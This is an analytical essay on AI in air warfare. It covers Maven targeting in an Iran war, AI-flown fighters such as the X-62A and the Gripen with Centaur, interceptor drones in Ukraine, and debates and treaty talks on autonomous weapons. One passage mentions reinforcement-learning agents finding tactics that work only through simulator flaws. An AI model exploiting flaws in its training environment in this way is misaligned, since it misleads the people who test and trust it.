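American staffs used the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform powered by Palantir software, from the start of the Iran war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with its help and 13,000 in the first month, an average of about 400 a day after the first day. Staffs had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, so the first-day figure is weak evidence of how fast AI can plan.

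People could have reviewed each target even at 1,000 a day. At ten minutes per target, the work would take 167 hours, or seven people on duty around the clock. Without such a review, a 3 per cent error rate, like that of the best tool in DASH 3, would mean acting on as many as 30 flawed plans a day. Nobody has published an error rate for Maven that would allow a real estimate. Automation bias can also make the review less reliable.

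The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, brought these concerns to public attention. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer's criticism does not establish that AI selected the school.

The number of targets hit is also a poor measure of success. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. A war can go badly even when the strikes succeed, so this does not show that the software chose targets badly. The American strikes were also mostly against targets on the ground, so they provide little evidence about whether AI helps aircraft survive.

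### The tool that "saved a lot of aircraft"

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, made the most direct claim about survival. He told a Senate committee on 12 May 2026 that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over the previous 60 days. According to *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), American intelligence agencies had Top Secret information about Iranian threats, but many aircrews and drone operators could receive only Secret information. People needed 20 to 30 minutes to convert a report and get it to a crew. Using the tool's AI "bots", a team of nine did this in two or three seconds.

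The tool therefore delivered information, much as Link 16 does, and crews decided how to respond. It did not propose plans or choose targets. Conley described the people as "on the loop", but they were supervising the release of intelligence, not the firing of a weapon.

A faster warning could save an aircraft. A drone flying at 90 metres a second covers 108 to 162 kilometres during a wait of 20 to 30 minutes, so it could fly into range of a missile battery long before the warning arrived. In three seconds it covers 270 metres. However, the tool cannot remove delays in detecting the battery, and an error in the conversion could send a crew towards the threat instead of away from it.

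There is much less published evidence for the number of aircraft saved. Conley said his command had data, but he gave no figures at the hearing and did not explain what counted as a save. An alert followed by a change of course does not prove that an aircraft was saved, because the battery might not have fired or might have missed. According to Seck, hostile fire had brought down only two American aircraft over Iran by then. Losses this low are consistent with Conley's claim, but they would also be expected if earlier strikes had destroyed most of Iran's air defences.

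Analysts could make a better estimate from records of the alerts. They could compare each aircraft's original route with the later positions of Iranian batteries and with any missiles those batteries fired. They could also compare flights made while the tool was working to similar flights made during outages, as historians have tried to do for Teaball. The claim that the tool delivered warnings much faster is credible, but until the command releases such data, the claim that it saved many aircraft rests on Conley's word.

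## AI that flies the interceptor

The planning tools in the DASH experiments give people a plan to carry out. Other software flies the aircraft itself. SAGE kept sending the fighter new headings as the target moved, but the controller of an autonomous aircraft sends a task. The task specifies a target, an area to stay inside, limits such as a minimum height and a minimum distance from other aircraft, and whether the aircraft may fire. Software on board then chooses the turns, climbs and speeds.

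Ground controllers could never steer a fighter through a close fight. A jet that turns at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) while flying at 250 metres a second changes its heading by about 11 degrees a second. An instruction based on its heading ten seconds earlier could be wrong by 110 degrees, so pilots always flew close fights themselves. Onboard software can react at once and keep flying when the enemy jams the data link, but the jamming also blocks any order to stop.

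Much of this software learns by reinforcement learning, the same trial-and-error method that trained the strike planner. The program, called an agent, flies simulated fights. It gains or loses points depending on the results, such as gaining them for hitting the opponent and losing them for crashing. It can discover tactics that no pilot taught it, but some may work only because of a flaw in the simulator.

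### From a simulator to a real F-16

On 20 August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ended its AlphaDogfight Trials with five simulated dogfights between an agent built by Heron Systems, a small American company, and an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. The agent won 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the contest. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Banger wore a virtual-reality headset, flew with a joystick and never fired a shot. The agent had scored 213 kills against rival programs and lost 16 times. Banger had watched those fights and survived longer by evading.

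Five fights against one pilot are a small sample. An agent that won only 55 per cent of its fights would win five in a row about one time in twenty. Banger never got off a shot, which suggests a much bigger advantage, but the simulation contributed to that advantage. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, points out that the agent had perfect information. A real pilot has to find the opponent and may lose sight of it in a turn. Fortune (2020) reports that the agent aimed its guns more accurately than Banger, which is much easier for a program that always knows where the target is. The agents also had not yet learned to follow safety rules, according to Defense News (2024).

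DARPA and the US Air Force then moved the work to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software could fly it. In the first flights, in December 2022, agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems, but some results differed from those in the simulator.

In September 2023 the X-62A, flown by AI, flew against a crewed F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first such test in the air. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose passes. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes an officer who said the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*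 reports that safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

These flights tested whether an agent could fly dangerous manoeuvres safely and whether pilots would trust it. According to Edwards Air Force Base, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights in under a year, which shows they could correct the agents quickly. The flights are good evidence that AI can fly a fighter safely at close quarters, but they do not show whether it would beat the pilot in the other aircraft, because officials published no score for the dogfights.

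A test in April 2026 dealt with part of the information problem. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports that an agent completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor on the X-62A. An infrared sensor measures a target's direction well but does not directly measure its distance, so the agent had less information than Heron's did in 2020. It is unclear how many other attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape. A parallel programme tested safety rules that stop an agent from exceeding limits its operators set.

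### Beyond visual range

Reflexes matter less at long range, and timing matters more. Suppose two fighters fly straight at each other at 300 metres a second each. One fires and then turns 60 degrees. On many fighters, this keeps the target just inside the radar's field of view, so the fighter can still send updates to its missile. After a minute, the aircraft are roughly 10 kilometres farther apart than if both had flown straight on, and the enemy's missile may fall short. Waiting longer before firing gives the fighter's missile a better chance of hitting, but brings the fighter closer to the enemy's missile. The right moment depends on the range of the enemy's missile, and the Rafale pilots over Kashmir apparently misjudged that range.

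Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter in three such tests over the Baltic, with a safety pilot ready to take over. *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (Joint Forces News, 2025), a press release from the jet's manufacturer, describes how Centaur took control, manoeuvred and "cued the pilot to fire". *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* (Defence Industry Europe) describes Centaur issuing "fire commands". Both phrases could describe a signal to the pilot, but readers could easily take the second to mean that the software fired.

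On the third flight, the opponent was an older, crewed Gripen D, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. Arctic Today's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* adds that the testers varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes cut off Centaur's data from the command network. Cutting off that data is one of the more useful tests for battle management, because an enemy may jam the network. But Saab and Helsing published no count of simulated hits or losses.

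Centaur had trained by fighting itself in a simulator, gaining what Helsing calculates is the equivalent of 50 years of pilot experience, according to *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with AI in charge* (2025). That figure is a poor measure of how well Centaur would do against people, because an opponent with the same habits may never try what a human enemy would.

DARPA is now working on the same problem with several aircraft at once. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown an ordinary F-16 fitted with a kit called VENOM. The pilot stays in the cockpit and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI now routinely flies mock dogfights within visual range and that longer-range combat is the next step. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft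 autonomous combat* reports that the tests should expand from one aircraft to several over 12 to 24 months. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the programme until July, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform in real war and how far people can trust it.

### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

The US Air Force is also buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to accompany its fighters. They have no pilot aboard to take over from the software, so any human control has to come by data link. In October 2026, an F-22 took tactical control of one of them, the YFQ-44A, in flight (Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*).

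The first two types have both fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile with its own seeker. The YFQ-44A did so in July, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). The YFQ-42A did so in a test announced on 30 November, but its target was digital (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). That shot could show that the missile left the weapons bay safely and that the aircraft carried out its orders, but not that it could destroy an enemy.

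Earlier flights tested whether the aircraft executed "operator commands" precisely, according to the Air Force, quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). The Air Force has already ordered both types into production. In December, four of the aircraft began their largest evaluation so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*, but no results on simulated kills or losses have appeared.

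### Ukraine's interceptor drones

Ukraine has the only large combat record with interceptor drones. Its crews fly small, cheap interceptors into Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches by the hundred, or detonate the interceptors close to them. Crews use radar and the country's network of acoustic sensors to find out where to send the interceptor, and the pilot then usually steers using its camera.

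Some interceptors can now fly the last part of an interception themselves. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, describes a demonstration of the P1-SUN, a roughly $1,000 interceptor from the Ukrainian company SkyFall. The software had trained on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions, and it marked the target on the screen long before the pilot could have seen it. The pilot flew towards the target, ordered the interceptor to follow it and let go of the controls. The interceptor then steered itself, and the pilot pressed a button to approve the strike.

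Published success rates for interceptor drones vary widely. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives a mission success rate above 60 per cent, and United24 Media quotes President Zelensky's figure of 68 per cent. C4ISRNET (2026) reports that interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed just over 1,500 Russian drones, or about 24 per 100 sorties.

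Both could be right if the higher rates count only sorties that reached a target. At 60 per cent success, 1,500 kills would require 2,500 such sorties, so about 40 per cent of all sorties would have reached a target. Crews may also have sent two or three interceptors after the same drone.

None of these rates measures automatic guidance, because people flew most of the sorties. SkyFall credits AI with dozens of strikes between November 2025 and June 2026, among thousands of interceptions. Phoenix commands drone operations in one of Ukraine's most effective interceptor units, according to a Military Times article carried by C4ISRNET. He told Military Times that his pilots mostly fly by hand because the AI features sometimes don't work.

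RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* judges that image recognition, which lets the Octopus interceptor guide itself at the end of its flight, significantly improves its chance of a hit, but gives no number. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat* cites reported interception rates "as high as 95 percent" for the American-made Merops, which also guides itself at the end. That figure is a best result, not an average. A US Army officer told Janes that Merops had destroyed about $200 million worth of Shaheds with $15 million worth of interceptors. That ratio depends heavily on the price assigned to a Shahed, and estimates range from $35,000 to over $100,000.

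Automatic guidance may matter more against Russia's new jet-powered drones. Suppose an interceptor flies at 300 kilometres an hour and its camera can pick out a target 500 metres away. If it chases a propeller-driven Shahed flying at 180, the pilot has 15 seconds to line up the hit. A jet-powered drone flying at 450 is too fast to catch from behind, and if the interceptor meets it head-on, the pilot has only 2.4 seconds. Ukraine said on 8 December that an AI-guided interceptor had destroyed a jet-powered Geran-5 in this way, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026).

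One success is not enough to calculate a hit rate, and the published rates for jet-powered drones combine all types of defence. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jet-powered drones got through the defences in a week of late November, which implies that Russia launched about 1,100. The defences stopped 91 per cent of other drones. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that a week later Ukraine's commander-in-chief put the rate for jet-powered drones at 80 per cent.

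### Better flying or better results

Of the fighter tests, only AlphaDogfight has a published exchange ratio, and it took place in a simulator. The later tests show that AI can fly a real fighter, follow safety rules and use real sensors. AI would need all of these abilities before it could help a force win more fights, but nobody has yet shown that it would help.

In Ukraine, better final guidance would improve only one step of the engagement sequence. If 40 per cent of sorties reach a target and 60 per cent of those destroy it, raising the second figure to 90 per cent would lift kills from 24 to 36 per cent of sorties. Raising the share that reach a target from 40 to 60 per cent would have the same effect. Phoenix thought the greatest need was for better radar, which would help more sorties reach a target.

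Ukraine could measure the effect of automatic guidance by having crews fly identical interceptors and switch the guidance on or off at random before each sortie. Distinguishing a kill rate of 24 per cent from one of 34 per cent would take about 320 sorties with guidance and 320 without. In February, Ukraine's crews together flew that many every three days.

The largest benefit may come from freeing up pilots, whom DroneXL describes as scarcer than interceptors. If 60 drones arrive within half an hour and each interception takes ten minutes, ten pilots who each fly one interceptor at a time can attempt 30 interceptions. If each pilot could supervise three interceptors at once, they could attempt all 60, even if the software flew no better than they do. This would improve battle management because the defence could handle more targets before becoming saturated.

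People still make most of the command decisions. In some ways the division of work has changed little since SAGE:

| Aircraft | Who chooses the target | What steers | Who orders the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-106 under SAGE | Officer on the ground | Ground computer, then the pilot | Pilot |
| Gripen E with Centaur | Test team, in advance | Software on board | Pilot, when cued |
| P1-SUN | Pilot | Pilot, then software on board | Pilot |
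| MaXon interceptor | Operator | Software on board | Operator, before the final approach |

The interceptor from MaXon, a Ukrainian start-up, goes furthest in automation. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors* says the system automates 95 per cent of the interception cycle, but this figure doesn't measure how often it hits. The operator picks a track and gives the order to engage. The interceptor then flies to the target, identifies it as an enemy drone and attacks. The operator therefore commits to the attack before the camera has a close view, much as Bomarc's operators did, although MaXon's software makes a further check. It is unknown how often the software would mistake a friendly drone for a Shahed.

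SkyFall is testing a system that launches interceptors automatically when radar detects an attack. A person could still approve each strike while the interceptor is in flight, but DroneXL notes that nobody has publicly explained what would happen to that approval when hundreds of Shaheds arrive faster than operators can authorise strikes.

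## The case for and against giving AI command

Interceptor drones such as MaXon's already steer themselves, but a person still gives the order to attack. That order is part of command, the authority to set aims, accept risks and order the use of force. Command is distinct from calculation, which is working out what is happening and what each option would probably achieve, and from control, which is directing forces to carry out an order and correcting them as things change.

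Suppose 20 missiles are approaching a port and an airbase that have 15 interceptors between them. A computer can calculate where each missile will land and which interceptors can reach it. An officer sets an aim by deciding to protect the port first, and accepts a risk by letting the batteries fire while friendly jets are nearby. The officer must then order the launch. Control includes switching a battery to another missile once its first target has fallen.

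People already put parts of command into software. The formula that assigns weapons to targets gives each target a value, which expresses an aim as a number. In automatic mode, Patriot orders the use of force by itself, within criteria that people wrote earlier. An AI commander in the full sense would also choose the criteria. It might decide to stop defending an airbase, or to fire on weaker evidence because a raid was growing. No air defence system is publicly known to have that authority.

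The planned American "Autonomous Warfare Command" is a type of headquarters, not a proposal to give AI command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo has since set deadlines for organising it.

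### The case for

The usual argument for letting AI order the use of force is speed. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that General Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, wants AI to speed up decisions. A crew that approves each shot individually can run out of time before firing most of its interceptors. Even Hawley, a critic of Patriot's automatic mode, accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass ballistic missile attack.

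But one human order can cover many targets. In the earlier example of 20 missiles, the crew had 111 seconds to launch. A commander who took 30 seconds to approve firing at the whole raid would leave 81 seconds, and a computer could assign all the interceptors at once. Saturation is therefore a good reason to stop approving shots one at a time, but a weaker reason to remove the commander. Group approval fails when there is no time for even one decision, as with interceptors in orbit, or when a friendly aircraft may be mixed in with the raid.

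AI also has a better memory than people and doesn't get frightened. Colonel Ohlund said memory was one reason the best tool did so well in DASH 3. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that a robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, and that fear and anger cannot distort its judgement. Under stress, the crew of USS Vincennes reported that a climbing airliner was descending.

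These are mainly advantages in calculation. Commanders can use an AI adviser with the whole briefing in memory and still make the decision themselves. Consistency is also a disadvantage when the software is wrong, because every crew that relies on it is likely to make the same mistake.

The Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon in 2012 to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists. In a 2016 study, the board listed poor data links and dangerous missions among the conditions in which autonomy is most useful. An aircraft that can choose its own targets can keep fighting when the enemy jams its link to headquarters.

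But an aircraft without a link keeps acting on its last orders, so its commander has to decide beforehand how long those orders remain valid. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator, which means it must stop if jamming has cut its link.

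The board's point about dangerous missions is strongest for aircraft, because an uncrewed jet can fly towards enemy missile batteries without risking a pilot. But the pilot is safe because they are not in the jet, whether a person or an AI commands it. A remote operator is just as safe as a programmer, and Ukraine's drone pilots already choose targets from a distance. AI command protects more people than remote command only where remote command is impossible or would need crews close to the front. It can also move the risk to others. Patriot protected troops on the ground in 2003, but its mistakes killed three friendly airmen.

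Some officials fear that an opponent will automate first. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of a Western press report, describes a revised Pentagon doctrine on choosing targets. Under current rules, people initiate actions. According to the doctrine, AI might later initiate them under human control, and the speed of war and rivals' progress might require fully autonomous systems.

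Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, warns against rushing. "Speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen," he said, in remarks carried by PureSource News. The argument for rushing is also flawed when applied to missile defence, because a missile takes the same time to arrive whether a person or a computer launched it. An opponent's AI commander would make the defenders' task harder only by sending larger, better-timed or less predictable raids. The fear is more reasonable for fights between aircraft, where each side reacts to the other's last move and a few seconds can decide who fires first.

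### The case against

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objects most strongly to the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users will probably not know what these weapons will hit, or when and where, and that the problem is far worse with AI that can respond differently to the same input.

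Rare situations can cause most of an AI system's errors, and testers can easily miss them. Suppose 99 per cent of the tracks a system processes resemble those in its tests, and it misjudges one in 1,000 of these. The other 1 per cent are unlike any in the tests, and it misjudges half of them. Its overall error rate is then about 0.6 per cent, six times the rate in the tests, and the unfamiliar tracks cause more than four-fifths of the errors. This is an argument against letting AI order the use of force or decide which risks to accept. If the AI only supplies a calculation and a person makes the decision, that person may still notice that something is odd.

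People handle unfamiliar problems badly too. In DASH 3, the best tool outperformed the staff on deliberately unfamiliar problems. But everyone in that experiment had a briefing that covered the problem, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had no briefing on the false tracks they would see.

An enemy can also create strange situations deliberately. The American directive lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of failure, and requires tests against opponents who adapt. Fixed rules are especially easy to exploit. If a ship fires automatically only at objects faster than 500 metres a second, an enemy who discovers this can send missiles at 490. Researchers have also repeatedly found small changes to a picture that make image-recognition software mislabel it.

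Human crews have a poor record against deception as well. Syrian missile crews fired at Israeli decoys in 1973 and again in 1982. A developer who discovers a trick can send a software correction to every battery, whereas an army has to retrain every crew. The directive requires developers to show, before a weapon enters service, that they can reprogram it quickly. Reprogramming helps only after the first successful deception, which may already have decided the outcome.

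Hawley worries about missile crews losing skill. The same loss could eventually affect command, because today's junior officers will later decide what the software is allowed to do. An officer who has never chosen targets under pressure may judge poorly which choices to delegate.

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Air forces managed without plotters once computers kept the tracks. But people still need to be able to judge whether a track makes sense for as long as they supervise the system.

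The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. Its programmers could not foresee what it would do, the commander did not choose the act, and punishing a machine makes no sense. His argument applies most clearly to a system that sets its own aims, and less clearly to a Patriot battery in automatic mode, because an officer chose that mode.

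American policy assigns responsibility to people anyway. Under the directive, anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. This settles who is answerable, but it may be unfair to an officer who had ten seconds to decide and a misleading screen. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, by Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), calls for limits in a system's design and oversight throughout its life, which would also make its designers and buyers answerable.

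Human decisions have not guaranteed accountability either. The US Navy disciplined nobody for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. After the Black Hawk shootdown of 1994, a court martial acquitted the only officer who was tried. An automatic system might leave a better record of why it fired, if its designers made it store the basis for each decision.

### What the law asks of a commander

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the best-known statement of a commander's duties. It defines attacks to include violence in defence, so shooting down an aircraft counts as one. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must also call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts many of the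 same duties.

Checking a target is largely calculation, which a computer may do better than a person, but deciding how much civilian harm is excessive is a matter of command. If the wreckage of an intercepted drone could fall on a crowded street, a computer can estimate the number of casualties, but someone has to decide whether saving a fuel depot justifies them. The ICRC argues that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but leaves some questions about them unresolved.

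Supporters of automation can reply that people can make that judgement beforehand, for instance by forbidding interceptions over a town unless the missile is heading for it. They can also point to human errors, such as when two F-15 pilots looked at friendly helicopters and still shot them down. New Lines Magazine cites estimates that friendly fire causes up to 20 per cent of wartime casualties, though it is more common on the ground than in the air. If a machine made fewer such mistakes in the same conditions, the duty to take feasible precautions would be a reason to use it.

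The ICRC doubts that more advanced weapons protect civilians, and says that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a serious warning about promises of precision, but weak evidence about any particular air defence system, because civilian deaths also depend on the choice of targets, the number of bombs and where the fighting takes place. The case for AI command is also unproven, since nobody has published a fair comparison of its mistakes with those of a trained crew.

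### Escalation

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former soldier, warns in *Army of None* (2018) of a "flash war", which he compares to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but no outside authority can stop two opposing air forces from fighting.

Even a small error rate produces repeated mistakes when forces meet often. Suppose the aircraft of two rival countries come close to each other 100 times a day, and each side's system mistakes a routine approach for an attack once in 10,000 encounters. One side will fire by mistake about every 50 days. People deciding how to respond may recognise the accident, but if the other side's system returns fire automatically, several aircraft may be lost before either headquarters knows what started the fight.

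In a wargame that RAND researchers described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One wargame cannot show how likely this is in a real crisis, but it shows that sensible people can set up their systems in a way that produces unintended escalation.

Automatic defence may also prevent escalation. When Israel and its allies stopped most of Iran's attack in April 2024, Israel responded with a limited strike. Heavy casualties would have made it much harder for Israel's leaders to choose a limited response. An interceptor that destroys a missile over its own country usually kills nobody on the other side. The danger lies mainly in letting a system shoot at crewed aircraft, follow them across a border or attack their base, and a system can be given authority to intercept missiles without being allowed to do any of these.

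### Whether missiles and crewed aircraft need the same rule

The two kinds of target differ in what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a track really is the attack it appears to be. If it is, it will kill N people unless the defenders stop it. If it isn't, there are M people aboard. Counting all these lives equally, and assuming there is only time for one decision, firing saves lives on average if

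p > M ÷ (M + N)

The chance that the interceptor hits cancels out, because it affects both sides equally. Three illustrative cases give very different thresholds:

| What the track may be | N | M | Lowest p that justifies firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile about to hit a barracks, or a friendly two-seat jet | 10 | 2 | 17 per cent |
| An enemy fighter far from any target, or a friendly two-seat jet | 0.5 | 2 | 80 per cent |
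| A missile about to hit a ship, or an airliner with 290 people aboard | 10 | 290 | 97 per cent |

A computer can apply these thresholds faster than a person can, but choosing them is part of command, because someone must decide how to weigh a pilot's life against that of a soldier in the barracks, and whether to value an airliner's passengers above a ship's crew.

Waiting is also more useful with an aircraft than with a ballistic missile. An aircraft 100 kilometres away and flying at 250 metres a second needs nearly seven minutes to arrive. In that time a crew can call it on the radio, ask another unit or send a fighter to look, and the pilot can answer or turn away. A ballistic missile does neither, so waiting mostly uses up chances to intercept it.

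These differences justify separate rules, but the 2003 shootdowns showed the danger of relying on the label "missile". It would be safer to base the rules on the object's measured motion. No fighter flies at 3 kilometres a second, so automatic fire at a well-tracked object moving that fast carries little risk of mistaken identity. Cruise missiles, drones and anti-radiation missiles can move like aircraft, so a person should normally approve shots at anything that could be an aircraft. A commander facing a mass attack could suspend that requirement in a set area for a set time, after ordering friendly aircraft to leave the area.

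Even this would not prevent a shot at a false track caused by interference, which is how Hawley explains Lieutenant White's death. Automatic fire at fast objects would therefore also need either confirmation from a second radar immune to the same interference or an interceptor that ignores slow targets.

### American policy

The American directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The appropriate level depends on the system. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, so a system with a human on the loop counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as four particular aircraft,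 but not any aircraft of a given type.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement for urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks are exempt, provided they engage only "materiel targets". The Pentagon has long defined materiel broadly enough to include aircraft. The exemption therefore seems to treat an incoming missile and a crewed bomber alike, although mistakenly shooting down the bomber could kill its crew.

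The 2023 version added procedures but no major new limits, according to experts who spoke to Breaking Defense. It also applies only to weapons, so software that proposes targets for people to approve may fall outside it, even if they approve nearly every target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would close much of this gap. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update and warns that people often confuse the categories.

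President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year, so that the AI systems the Pentagon adopts "respect the chain of command". The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest available.

The memorandum also affects who sets limits on military AI. New Lines Magazine describes a dispute between Hegseth and the AI company Anthropic over fully automated weapons. According to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, agencies must now end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict government use of their AI, and accountability for military AI rests with the chain of command. These rules keep elected and appointed officials in charge of policy, but they remove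 a check by the people who know the software's weaknesses best.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. It would permit other autonomous weapons but limit their types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of their use. An automatic defence against missiles could meet those conditions. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a system that fires at a crewed fighter, since the target is a machine but the shot may well kill the pilot.

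In August 2026, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. They wanted negotiations to begin at a November conference in Geneva for parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty already bans blinding lasers, but its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

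A majority at the conference supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night, 20–21 November. At about 2 a.m. it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold favours a treaty and considers the result a defeat.

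The members gave a group of experts until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss hosts called this a "significant step forward". Campaigners counted 98 countries that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. Those countries could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did with landmines, but it would bind the major military powers only if they joined.

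The ICRC has continued its campaign with *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, which calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A treaty limited to that ban would not affect most air defence.

### Russia and China

Russia maintains that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. In a 2024 paper cited by JURIST, Russia argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests. Russia and the United States blocked a binding mandate in November, but only the United States favoured voluntary standards.

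China sounds closer to supporting a ban. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A paper it submitted to the UN talks in 2022 separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones that stay under human control. Under its definition, a weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

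Hardly any real weapon meets all five conditions. A crew can switch off Patriot or Aegis, so neither would qualify even in automatic mode. An AI commander directing a whole air defence network would also be acceptable under this definition if it had a working off switch, however little time anyone had to use it.
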